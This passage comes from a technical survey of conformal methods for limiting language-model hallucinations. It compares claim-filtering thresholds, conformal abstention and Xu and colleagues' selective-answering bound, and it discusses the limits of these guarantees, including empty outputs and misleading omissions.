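| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 3.60 points | 6.45 points |
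| Cherian and colleagues' method | 1.63 | 2.12 |
| Adaptive method | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Separate threshold for each kind | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The share of Gemma's descriptions of artworks that were free of errors rose most, from 65% to 81%. These figures are averages over 100 random splits, so they hide the variation between splits. Within a single kind of text, the standard deviation was typically about 6 points for the adaptive method, compared with less than 4 for the single threshold.

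The adaptive method distributes the deletions more fairly but hardly reduces them. It removed 82.0% of the correct claims for Mistral and 80.7% for Gemma, compared with 82.2% and 81.3% for the single threshold. Better confidence scores would probably help more. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and Rubashevskii and colleagues compared only 40 of its labels with human judgments. The agreement was good (an F1 score of 0.90), but such a small sample can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

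### Answering or declining

For short answers there is little to filter, so the system either answers or says that it doesn't know. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have the model write several answers and judge how many agree. The system answers if the agreement reaches a cut-off, which conformal risk control sets as low as the calibration questions allow. Only wrong answers count as losses, so with α = 0.1 the system may give at most nine wrong answers on 99 calibration questions. Abstentions never count as errors, so a system that always abstains meets any target.

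The rule controls the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. As with singletons on multiple-choice exams, it does not control the share of given answers that are wrong. Suppose two systems each give 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, so both meet a 5% target. If one answers 800 questions, about 6% of its answers are wrong. If the other answers only 100, half of its answers are wrong.

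Xu and colleagues argue for controlling the error rate among the given answers, because users can see whether the system has answered. In their method, the user chooses the share of questions to answer, and calibration finds the matching cut-off on an uncertainty score. They then use Bayes' rule to bound the accuracy of the given answers:

accuracy ≥ (share of right answers kept) × (overall accuracy)/(share of questions answered).

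If a model is right on 50% of the questions, and the system answers 40% of the questions while keeping 64% of the model's right answers, then 0.64 × 0.50/0.40 = 80% of the system's answers are right. The exact formula also includes small corrections for sample size.

The guarantee on the share of questions answered follows from the usual rank argument, but the accuracy bound is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues treat the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy. Apart from the small corrections, the bound then equals the share of right answers among the calibration questions that the system would have answered. This is a reasonable estimate, but true accuracy on new questions could be below it almost half the time. A lower confidence limit, as in selective classification, would guard against this. The user can choose the share of questions to answer, but not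 the accuracy.

Their uncertainty score is a more convincing contribution. It measures how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge add to the model's internal representation, how far they change its direction, and how closely the result resembles the representations typical of right answers. A trained classifier combines these measurements with the model's token probabilities.

With Gemma-3-4B, the score separated right from wrong answers better than eight existing scores on all six collections tested. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the next best score, but the gap on CommonsenseQA was only 0.72 to 0.71. Accuracy among the answers given averaged 75.0%, the highest of all the methods. The score needs a lot of labelled data. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each collection to build it and only 10% to calibrate the cut-off.

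### What the reader receives

An empty output counts as a success under claim filtering and under abstention in the style of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, whereas an empty multiple-choice set counts as a miss. Neither method guarantees that the reader gets the right answer. For example, if a system is asked for the capital of Australia, a claim filter could delete "Canberra" and leave only the true statement that the capital is not the largest city.

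Omissions can also mislead. Suppose a model lists three side effects of a drug and is unsure about the most dangerous one. The filter may delete it and keep the two mild ones. The remaining text contains no false claim, but a patient could conclude that the drug is safe. Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them would reduce this risk, and the guarantee would still apply to the unmarked claims.

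Quach and colleagues show how to guarantee both a set with at least one acceptable report and a selection of sentences that are all correct. If each guarantee has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. With an error rate of 10% for each, at least 80% of questions would then get both an acceptable report and an error-free selection. The coverage ceiling still applies to the set of reports, because it must contain an acceptable one, while the selection can be empty.
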